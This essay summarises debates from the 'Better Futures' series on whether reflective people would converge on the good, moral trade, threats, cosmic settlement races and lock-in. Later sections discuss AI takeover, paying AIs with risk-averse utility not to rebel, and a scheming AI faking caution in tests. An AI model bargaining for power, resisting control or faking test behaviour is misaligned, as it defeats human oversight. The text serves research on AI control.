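People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. This might suggest humanity is close to agreement and only needs better information.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most of this agreement is about means. Health helps with nearly any aim, so someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both build hospitals. If they could instead design minds from scratch, the first might create minds in featureless bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might create minds that achieve everything they want but feel very little. Each would see the other's work as mostly a waste.

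Some agreement also comes from social pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval is sincere, but people who started with the same beliefs and faced no such pressure might not have come to disapprove.

People's moral views may be similar today only because nobody has yet reflected for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. The walkers are bound to be close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People who can redesign their own minds, and who rely on AI advisers with different training, could diverge much further still.

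The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader called OscarD noted that if reflection is a random walk, the expected distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. Adding a pull to this model changes it completely. Let x be the distance between someone's view and the view that the best arguments favour, and let each round of thought change it to

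xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)·xₜ + noise

where k is the fraction of the distance that good arguments close each time. If k is zero, a person who starts at x = 0 will typically be about 1,000 steps away after a million rounds, where a step is the typical size of the noise. If k is just 1%, the typical distance levels off at about 7 steps. So a weak but steady pull would be enough to keep people close together, however long they reflected. The image of the walkers doesn't help to decide whether there is such a pull.

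### Whether moral progress would continue

Past moral progress might be evidence that people would converge on the good. People no longer defend slavery, women have gained rights, and so many people now value democracy that most dictatorships pretend to be democratic. If people came to these views because they grew wiser or better educated, further progress seems likely.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several other explanations for the spread of liberal values. These values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to win wars and industrialise first. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once AIs do all the work. Or countries may have adopted similar values because that made trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations implies that values will keep improving. People would also tend to see history as progress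 whatever had happened, because they judge the past by their own values.

By some standards, the record is mixed. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and they now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian might also regret smaller families. If the US fertility rate had stayed at four or more children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive.

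Much of the clearest moral progress happened because people who suffered an injustice organised against it. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. Developers could design digital servants to enjoy their servitude, so they might not organise either. Many of the most important questions about how to use distant galaxies concern beings like these, so the way people ended past injustices may not help much.

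OscarD was more hopeful. He suggested that people who are richer, happier and less damaged by childhood have more capacity to think about ethics, and that even if most people never seek the good for its own sake, the few who do can influence everyone else over many generations. He compared them to a slow, steady tug on an oil tanker, which is very similar to the 1% pull in the model. Moorhouse answered that the very rich can still spend their leisure on other things, and that bad moral ideas may spread better than good ones. OscarD granted the second point but thought true ideas would still gain some influence unless false ones had a systematic advantage. A small pull does seem to be enough, but it moves people towards the most persuasive ideas, which is good only if those are also the best ideas.

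### Advice that nobody has to take

AI advisers could make good moral arguments far easier to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who speculated that human brains may be about as suited to philosophy as dogs are to walking on their hind legs. AIs could correct people's factual mistakes, point out contradictions, and make arguments that no human would have thought of.

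People would still have to want such advice. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Someone with a superintelligent adviser could likewise ask how best to serve her religion or protect the wilderness, and rule out any answer that questioned those aims.

People may also turn down advice they expect to be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. The buyer suspects that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would see their idealised self as an alien creature whose wishes they have no reason to obey. They refer readers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized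 values*.

Advisers could explain their reasoning, but an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought, with a much better mind, might not convince her now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would at least become less overconfident about their morals as they became more intelligent. The reply was that, even if there are moral facts, many people might not act on the right views.

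Better moral knowledge can redirect only people who want whatever turns out to be best, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. People who want particular things they believe to be good, or the good *de re*, may be just as generous, but they would keep pursuing those things even after learning that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few people today have much *de dicto* motivation.

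### With or without moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people are more likely to come to share moral beliefs, but facts that hold independently of what anyone wants may require things that nobody wants. They expect the correct moral view to strike most people as very weird.

Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives a person some motivation to do it. If it does, people who suspect that doing right would require them to give up a lot have a reason to avoid learning what is right, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. A man who owned a thousand galaxies could tell his adviser never to raise the subject. If belief doesn't bring motivation, everyone could know what is right and carry on as before, like the many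 people who agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay assumes reflection is the way to discover moral facts. If people perceive right and wrong through some sort of moral sense, reasoning might not reveal those facts, and AIs without that sense could be poor guides. But that would make convergence through AI-assisted reflection even less likely.

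If there are no objective facts about value, and the good is whatever a person would want after ideal reflection, then people are more likely to be motivated to pursue it, but different people have little reason to reach the same answer. An objectively correct method of reflection could lead them to agree, but anyone who doubts that there are objective values will probably also doubt that such a method exists.

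Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, both become classical utilitarians, so they agree that only pleasure and pain matter and that more pleasure is always better. That is more agreement than most philosophers reach, but they still have to decide what pleasure is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones no human has ever had. Ana settles on short, simple bursts of bliss, repeated without end, while Ben chooses enormous minds whose joy takes centuries to unfold. If there are no moral facts, nothing about the experiences themselves shows that either of them is mistaken.

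Most people will disagree about far more than this. They may value different things besides pleasure, or trade them off at different rates. They can also reflect in different ways. When a neat theory has a horrifying implication, for example, one person may reject the theory while another decides that the horror was a bias. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these open choices free parameters. They think it extremely unlikely that shared human preferences would lead even two people to settle all of them the same way.

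Whether this ruins the future depends on how much each disagreement reduces its value. Suppose ethics leaves 50 independent choices open and two reflective people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If each disagreement removes 5% of the remaining value, one person's ideal future still keeps about 78% of its value, on average, by the other's standards. If each disagreement halves the value, only about 8% is left. So the case against convergence holds only if small differences are common and each removes a large share of the value.

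### Would humans look like paperclippers to each other?

Carlsmith takes up this question in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, starting from a worry that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised about AIs. Two goals that agree closely in ordinary situations may diverge when somebody pursues one of them to an extreme. An AI with nearly the right idea of happiness might therefore fill the universe with something worthless. Such an AI is usually called a paperclip maximiser, or paperclipper.

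Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to people, since nothing in it depends on the agent being a machine. He imagines classical utilitarians who split, after reflection, into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, each faction should see the others as paperclippers. He notes that some of his friends would happily accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky has given as an example of a future that has lost nearly all its value.

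People who worry about AI also often argue that an AI with a kludge of drives could settle on many different aims once it starts to reflect. Failed predictions can expose false beliefs about the world, but no similar test exists for final aims. Carlsmith points out that human motives look like a kludge too. Humans start closer to each other than to AIs, since they share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge. He calls the idea that humans would robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

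He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that most people are paperclippers to each other. A person who followed that reasoning to its end would distrust everyone else and even her own future self, who might change slightly after reading a book. He thinks the argument needs an account of when and why similar goals diverge.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's ratings of possible futures follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If Ana picks a future that is 10 standard deviations above average by her ratings, Ben should expect it to be 9 above average by his, so he loses very little even though her choice is extreme. Her choice would be disastrous for him only if the correlation breaks down among extreme futures. That is plausible if their ratings correlate only because the same means, such as money or health, serve both their goals, but less clearly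 so if they value some of the same things for their own sake.

A reader replied to Carlsmith that having different values can't be enough to make others a threat. If powerful beings with different values made the world worse for everyone else, population growth would be bad for each person already alive, since it adds billions of people whose values differ from theirs, and that seems wrong. This is a fair point about life on Earth, where people trade with each other and hold each other back, but Carlsmith was asking what one person would do with all the galaxies and nobody to stop them.

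### The case for convergence

Greenblatt is more optimistic about people who reflect. By "good" he means roughly what he would think good after a long process of reflection that didn't go wrong. He thinks many of the intuitions that turn people against creating large amounts of value are biases, and that people would care less about them if they were much smarter and understood where those intuitions came from. He expects people who reflect in this way to end up with more similar views, and to favor putting a great many resources to use. He bases this on broad intuitions and what he calls some vague historical analysis, and says he isn't hugely confident.

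People could also come to act alike without sharing every intuition. One commenter on the series suggested that rational post-humans might treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence, because equally rational peers have different ones, and defer to something like an annual survey of everyone's considered opinions. This would work well if there were moral facts for the survey to track. If there aren't, Ana has no obvious reason to give up her favourite experiences because most people prefer Ben's.

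Someone else predicted that an ideal process of reflection starting from his brain alone would give the same answer as one starting from everybody's. He reasoned that his selfish wishes would be satisfied almost immediately, and that he would want everyone else's views to count in deciding the rest. Generous people could reach the same result from different starting points in this way, but the reasoning doesn't apply to people who don't want others' views to count.

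Barnett wasn't persuaded. He told Greenblatt that there are a vast number of ways to reflect, and that he saw no reason to expect most of them to lead to roughly the same place. He also asked what about humans made Greenblatt willing to leave the reflecting to them but not to AIs. Greenblatt replied that he would be happy with AIs that got to the same place, but that he trusted the process less the more its result depended on where it began. He guessed that leaving the future to other humans would cut its value, by his own standards, by a factor of 5 to 20, and that leaving it to unaligned AIs would cut it by a factor of 20 to 100. Comparing the two low estimates, or the two high ones, makes humans about four or five times better than AIs. But even Greenblatt, who defends convergence, expects to lose between 80% and 95% of the possible value because other people would reach different conclusions.

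MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities: hardly anyone converges on the good, humans converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens, or a large fraction of humans, AIs and aliens converges. They find the second less plausible than people tend to assume. If the good is a tiny target, human nature alone is too imprecise to bring everyone to it. Something else would have to cause the convergence, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that would presumably affect AIs too.

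This reasoning is a strong objection to the view that humans, and only humans, would converge exactly. It is a much weaker objection to Greenblatt, who expects people to end up with similar views and thinks that would have some value. Shared human nature could be far too weak to lead people to one exact view of the good and still be strong enough to lead them to similar ones.

Even if convergence is unlikely, the worlds where it happens may deserve most of the attention. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that if value depends on very many factors, any attempt to improve the future will still leave many of them wrong. A tenfold improvement might only raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ of the best possible to 10⁻⁹. Far more is at stake in worlds where people would get things systematically right unless a catastrophe stopped them. MacAskill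 agreed for a case with 100 factors but was less sure for one with 5, since a society might then get all but one of them right.

*Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar point about seeking power. If nobody converges, a person's best plan might seem to be to gain as much power as possible and use it for her own ideal. Suppose she holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she increases her power a hundredfold, she adds about one millionth of the possible value. If there is broad convergence, and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best one, she adds just as much by raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a devoted person could raise it by more than that.

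### When reflective people want different things

If reflective people do not converge, they could control most of the galaxies and each still be disappointed. Suppose they hold 90% of all resources, divided equally among groups with different final views. Each group assigns a value density of 100 to its own use of resources and 1 to unreflective uses. The table shows how much any one group would value the whole future, as a percentage of how much it would value a future in which it controlled everything.

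| Number of final views | Others' reflective uses at density 1 | Others' reflective uses at density 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |

Even if nine tenths of the universe belongs to people who have thought hard about what is good, they may reach 100 different final views. If each group sees nothing special in the others' projects, the future loses about 98% of its possible value by each group's standards. If each group values the others' projects a tenth as much as its own, the loss is about 90%, and having ten times as many groups barely increases it. Once there are many views, the loss depends more on how much reflective people value each other's conclusions than on how many conclusions they reach.

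In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 forum discussion, Moorhouse warned that describing futures as fractions of the best possible one can make them sound barren when they aren't. A future worth one 100,000th of the best could still be far better than the world today, and the joy and discovery in it would be just as real. One participant asked why anyone should aim for a narrow target that even Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to miss, when society could steadily improve from where it is now. Moorhouse hoped both approaches would lead to much the same actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

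Moorhouse also listed some views on which people could still expect a great future. Some people might value whatever is ultimately valuable and trust society to converge on it. Others might trust society's reflection to resemble their own ideal reflection closely enough. Both views depend on convergence, or something near it. Others may be content if their own neighbourhood goes well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere, and still others may want things that require very little from everybody else. Moorhouse thought all these positions were shakier than they first appear, though not hopeless. People in the last two groups could get nearly everything they want from a society that never agrees with them, if it is willing to make a deal.

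## Whether a reflective minority could gain most resources by trade

People who will never agree about what is good can still trade, and a small group could end up with most of the galaxies if everyone else prefers other things. In Greenblatt's example, 10% of people, weighted by wealth, reflect on their moral views and want vast amounts of computation for moral ends, while the other 90% compete for status without much reflection. The 90% may want the best land on Earth or the finest-looking stars, which use up very little of the matter and energy that could run computers. They bid up the price of land enormously, and the 10% buy computation cheaply.

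How much the reflective group can gain by trade depends on how little the majority cares about computation. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of every resource, so the reflective group has 10% of all wealth whatever the prices are, and it spends all of that wealth on computation.

| Share of the majority's wealth spent on computation | Share of all computation the reflective group gets |
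|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

Greenblatt admits that computation could become a status good. He thinks this is unlikely unless people reflect a great deal, in which case he also expects them to become more altruistic. But if the majority competes to own the largest galactic art installation, the result will be closer to the bottom row than the top row.

This already happens on a small scale. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners prefer his money. In a moral trade, at least one party judges the result better by its moral view, and neither judges it worse. For instance, people who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat its digital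 workers well.

The largest gains would come from dividing up the galaxies. Suppose most people want the common-sense utopia, which fits comfortably in the Milky Way, and a few are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the other 4 billion or so galaxies, both groups get nearly the best future they could have had.

### What the bargain needs

The two groups have to value different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several differences that could survive in a very advanced society. Some people may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some may care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or want their goods sooner. Some may be more willing to take a chance on a galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

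Promises also have to hold for a very long time. Someone who gives up land today in return for a galaxy may wait millions of years for a ship to arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible and to make it easy to find and negotiate trades that people would never have thought of.

The minority also needs property rights that others respect, and permission to use what it buys. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so a political decision about them may come before any market. A majority could ban activities that the minority values highly and it doesn't, even if they take place a billion light-years away. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the right moral view.

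Timing also matters, because the same bargaining procedure could leave altruists with far more if people used it early. Imagine a man who mainly wants a long, comfortable life but would also like to own as many galaxies as possible. Today he might give up any claim to the galaxies in return for guaranteed comfort. Once he is rich enough to have that comfort anyway, only galaxies would persuade him to trade, and altruists would have to outbid someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the last.

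### Using the same resources twice

Groups can sometimes do better by sharing resources than by dividing them. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could fill their galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good.

A simple rule shows when two groups with linear preferences would both gain from one. Let a be the value of the hybrid to the first group, as a fraction of what it would get from its own favourite use of the same resources, and let b be the same fraction for the second group. If they contribute x and y units, the first group gains when a(x + y) is greater than x, and the second when b(x + y) is greater than y. Adding these together gives

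a + b > 1

If the blissful, wise society scores 0.8 for each of two groups with equal resources, the scores sum to 1.6, and each group goes from half of what it could want to 80% of it. But suppose Ana wants short bursts of repeated bliss and Ben wants enormous minds with slow joys. They might find that any compromise scores only 0.05 for each of them, in which case they should keep their own galaxies and leave each other alone.

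MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little from trade between groups whose views are linear and don't discount the future, because such groups all want unlimited resources and each probably has a very particular use for them. Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than different ones. For example, two groups that both care about worship but serve different gods have no hybrid use of resources that would satisfy both, while either could probably strike a good bargain with environmentalists.

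### How much a small minority would get

Trade with people whose wants can be fully met could therefore go very well, but the galaxies would then belong to everyone with linear preferences, and only some of those people would be altruists. MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess was that altruists are about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population. If all altruists have linear preferences, this amounts to guessing that about one person in ten has them.

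Suppose that everyone starts equally rich and that people with satiable wants sell all their claims on distant galaxies. Suppose also that the altruists agree on the right moral view and produce 100 times as much value per unit of resources as anyone else.

| Altruists among everyone | Their share of resources after trade | Their share of all value | Value of the future, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
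| 1 in 100 | 10% | 92% | 10.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 1.1% |

If 1 person in 100 is an altruist, trade raises the value of the future from about 2% of the best possible to nearly 11%. If only 1 in 10,000 is, trade hardly helps. In both cases the future has far less than half the value of the best possible one, because altruists can buy out only the people who don't want galaxies.

The altruists' tenfold advantage could also shrink to twofold if superintelligent advisers led half of all people to discover that they had linear preferences. If the altruists disagreed after reflection, whatever advantage they had would be divided among their factions.

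### Threats

Someone who can offer a trade can often make a threat instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

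Even a few carried-out threats could cancel the gains from trade. Let t be the share of resources that people spend on carrying out threats, and let h be how bad each of those units is, compared with how good a well-used unit is. If people use everything else well, the value of the future is

V = (1 − t) − h·t

If h is 1 and t is 1%, the future keeps 98% of its value. If h is 100, the same 1% makes the future slightly worse than extinction. h may be high because a moral view gives suffering much more weight than happiness, or because bad things take far fewer resources to make than good ones.

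On views that put a ceiling on value, the result also depends on whether good and bad things offset each other before the ceiling applies. The table shows whether MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could lead to a mostly great future.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, good and bad offset, bad not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
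| Ceiling on value, good and bad offset, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Within reach |
| Ceiling on value, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Within reach |
| No ceiling, bad not much weightier | Uncertain | Unlikely without hybrid goods |
| No ceiling, bad much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely without hybrid goods |

People who care about doing good may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources by giving in to threats, even if nobody ever carries one out. A legal system might forbid threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept such a system or that it would last. They say they haven't looked into the problem closely, despite its importance.

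### Trade after a takeover

In Greenblatt's example, the reflective 10% can buy computation because the other 90% respect their property. An AI that had seized everything wouldn't need to buy from anyone. It would already have the land and the galaxies, and it would do every kind of work better than people can, so humans could receive a galaxy only as a gift.

If several AIs shared control, they could still trade with each other. Suppose a tenth of the power belonged to AIs that had reflected and wanted to do good, while the rest wanted only to protect their reward signals. The reflective AIs could offer to help protect those signals and take most of the galaxies in return. Such trade works as well among AIs as among humans, and fails for the same reasons. For example, AIs that wanted to cover every planet in solar panels would have no reason to sell any planets.

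Humans are in a much better bargaining position before a takeover, while the AI might still fail. But an AI with linear preferences would still demand a great deal. MacAskill told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that if the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, such an AI with an even chance of seizing it would want more than $500 trillion to refrain. If its chance were one in a billion billion, a tenth of a cent would be enough. If the whole universe were at stake and the odds were even, it would want more than half. If it also thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their word, they would have to promise it 98% of the universe.

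### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns to resources, so that they prefer a likely modest payment to a less likely universe. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100. Thornley and MacAskill suggest aiming for this utility function, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

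u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

α sets how risk-averse the AI is, and the main example uses 0.01. Utility rises quickly at first but can never exceed 1, so this AI values the whole universe barely more than $1,000. An AI with this utility function also takes the same gambles however rich it becomes.

Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of taking over, and q its estimate of the chance that humans will pay. If a failed rebellion leaves it with nothing, rebelling has an expected utility of about p. Accepting an offer of x dollars has an expected utility of q(1 − e^(−αx)). The AI therefore accepts if

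x > −ln(1 − p/q) / α

| Chance of takeover (p) | Chance of payment (q) | Payment needed when α is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | about $394 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent work. If α is too large, however, the AI is so timid that it would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might never come.

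These sums are negligible on a cosmic scale. Even if people promised a satiable AI an entire galaxy, they would give up only one part in 4 billion of the reachable resources. They would keep control of the rest, and could trade it, reflect on how to use it, or quarrel over it.

### Objections to the deal

The bottom row of the table shows the most obvious difficulty: no offer works when an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker AIs to come first, and hopes to pay them to reveal their real aims and help align their successors.

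In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter, Ryan, suspected that cautious AIs might take deals only until a takeover became easy. He also saw some advantage in AIs that rebel too early, because a failed takeover would alarm people far more than an AI's confession in a laboratory. Thornley replied that AIs would rebel early only if they had a real chance of success, so relying on early rebellions for evidence would be dangerous. He suggested giving an AI $100, telling it to donate the money to a particular charity, and watching whether it spent the money on something else. Ryan still thought a failed takeover would be much more convincing, but he guessed that risk-averse AIs would be preferable on balance.

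The AI must also believe the offer. People control nearly everything it sees, so a generous proposal could be one of 10,000 tests. MacAskill pointed out to Wiblin that an AI can't sue anyone who breaks a promise. Small payments help because developers can make them regularly and build a record of keeping their word, but a promise of half the universe would have no such record behind it.

Alex Mallen, who commented on a draft, worried that payment buys only work that people can judge, which would be a serious limitation in safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, when people can tell whether the work was good. The $394 would become about $633 if the AI had to wait five years for payment. Mallen still preferred to give AIs good aims, and saw risk aversion as a possible backup. Thornley agreed that it should be a backup.

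It is also unclear whether training can produce this kind of caution. Current models show only a little of it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and about 15% when the stakes were $10 million. At 15%, a model would accept a guaranteed payment as low as $4.25 million instead of a coin toss between $10 million and nothing, whereas Forethought's example AI would accept as little as $70.

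Training can make models more risk-averse, but the results are mixed. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they had been given those descriptions. They then changed the format of the test, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked at least as well, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious to accept good bets. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

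Dhoot and colleagues build on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which risk aversion learned at low stakes partly carried over to astronomical stakes. But a scheming AI that wanted the galaxies could fake caution in every such test. Forethought hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can pretend in this way. Mallen thinks the danger of pretence is about as great for risk aversion as for any other aim that developers try to instil.

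## Whether competition and early decisions would leave room for reflection

Trade only helps if whoever holds a galaxy can decide what to do with it, and competition might prevent that. If settlers who spend all their resources on reaching the next star keep beating settlers who spend some on other aims, the galaxies' resources will be spent on travel though nobody chose that. Early decisions could also leave little room for reflection, since a government or company might fix who gets which galaxies before anybody has thought much about what to use them for.

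### Spending everything on speed

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a race of this kind. A craft called a seed lands at a star and starts a colony, which grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. He also assumes that colonies want different things and are free to pursue them, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to end up in front.

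The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is what a colony owns after growing for s years, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. If the next star is x light-years away and seeds fly at speed v, the front advances at a speed of

x / (s + x/v)

Hanson argues that the settlers at the very front will be those who maximize this speed while keeping G at 1 or more.

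For example, suppose that building a seed takes 1 unit of resources, that 1 in 100 seeds survives, and that each flight takes 20 years. A colony that grows for 100 years before launching might have 1,000 units, enough to found 10 new colonies. One that launches after 60 years might have only 100 units, enough to found 1. But colonies that launch early take 80 years per star instead of 120, so they reach their thousandth star 40,000 years sooner. They also have no resources to spare, since each founds only one new colony on average. If they used a tenth of their resources to make anyone happy, that average would fall to 0.9, and after 100 generations there would be only about 0.003% as many colonies at the front as if they had used everything for seeds.

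Hanson expects even settlers who fall behind to hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations, if they keep their ancestors' preferences. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The settlers would use whatever supports fast growth. Capturing most of a star's light, or mining the star itself, may take too long to be worthwhile, so they would leave those resources alone.

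A great deal of matter and energy might therefore remain after the first wave of settlers. Hanson says he hasn't much considered slower waves with different preferences, which could use what the first wave left. A wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Reflective settlers might do quite well as a second wave, though the fast-growing resources would be gone.

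### Joining the race and stopping later

Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that people who want to fill the stars with happy lives can race as hard as anyone and lose almost no ground if they put off creating those lives until the race is over. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build a colony already has to carry an AI, star maps and a huge technical library. Instructions to create happy lives later might add a billionth to its stored data and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, much less than an unlucky collision with a meteorite would set it back.

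If the race never ended, even a trillionth would be too much, because faster probes would eventually surround slower ones. But the expansion of space limits the race to some billions of light-years. The instructions would probably survive the trip, since computers can compare copies and correct errors far better than genes can. Settlers who want happy lives would also have no reason to burn the last galaxies within reach, because there would be nowhere further to go.

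Hanson largely agreed, provided these settlers start with a large share of the front and compete as aggressively as the rest. He thought this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another reader wondered whether settlers could defend what they had won, or would have to use it all for weapons. Shulman thought they could at least use up the resources quickly on the computations they cared about, though an attacker might disrupt plans that took trillions of years.

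The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so go through many generations. With hops of 10 light-years, a front would pass through a billion generations in 10 billion light-years. Probes that fly directly to distant galaxies would need only a few. The paper adds that existing models of such long flights don't optimise for speed, so competition might still change how settlers behave.

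Shulman's argument seems to show that racing need not consume nearly everything. But it requires somebody to decide on a long-term aim, and build it securely into the probes, before the race starts.

### Whether patient people would win

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good*, argued more generally that natural selection doesn't favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection has produced mostly short-sighted creatures because animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal and parents can't pass on their values reliably. Organisations have a similar problem, since each new employee brings different values. Once people can build agents that plan far ahead and pass on their aims exactly, Christiano expects selection to favour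 patience.

In finance, patient investors consume less of their returns and gradually come to own a larger share of wealth. Christiano concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then. He thinks what people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic, so he expects altruists to gain influence.

A small difference in saving is enough. Suppose that everyone earns 5% a year, that altruists reinvest 90% of their returns, and that everyone else reinvests 80%. The altruists' wealth then grows by 4.5% a year and the others' by 4%. If altruists start with 1% of all wealth, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's after t years is

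(1/99) × (1.045/1.04)ᵗ

| Years | Altruists' share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.6% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% |

Nobody in this example persuades or robs anyone, yet the altruists own nearly everything after 2,000 years.

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that patient people may gain in this way but point out that patience can serve any aim. A man who values his own pleasure in a million years as much as his pleasure today will save as much as any altruist, and so will a patient fanatic. Some altruists may save very little because they want to help people who are suffering now. Among misaligned AIs, selection for patience would favour a schemer that wanted solar panels for ever over an AI that wanted only a good score this week.

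They also doubt that there will be enough time. If people divide up the galaxies a century from now, the altruists' share in the table will have risen from 1% to 1.6%, too little to matter much. Waiting longer might not help as much as the table suggests. Over 1,000 years of 4% growth, wealth multiplies by about 10¹⁷, and the supply of matter can't keep up with that indefinitely. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the volume they occupy grows at most with the cube of time, which is about 0.3% a year in the thousandth year and 0.0003% in the millionth. With growth that slow, a higher saving rate would increase a group's share very slowly.

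A commenter on Christiano's essay raised the further problem that AIs with stable values may be less efficient than AIs whose values drift, and that many AI researchers seemed happy to build the drifting kind. Christiano replied that he thought the probability that people would manage the transition was above 50% but below 90%.

### How early decisions could last

Someone might be able to settle the distant future this century, even though civilisation has changed constantly so far. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and had their plans upset by outsiders and new inventions, but advanced AI could remove each of these obstacles.

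This danger is usually called lock-in, but people use the term in different ways. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of a book by MacAskill, takes it to mean a time after which the values that control actions stop changing. MacAskill now prefers a looser definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which an event locks in some feature of the world if it greatly reduces uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. A locked-in world can therefore keep changing, as long as the event has narrowed down where it will end up.

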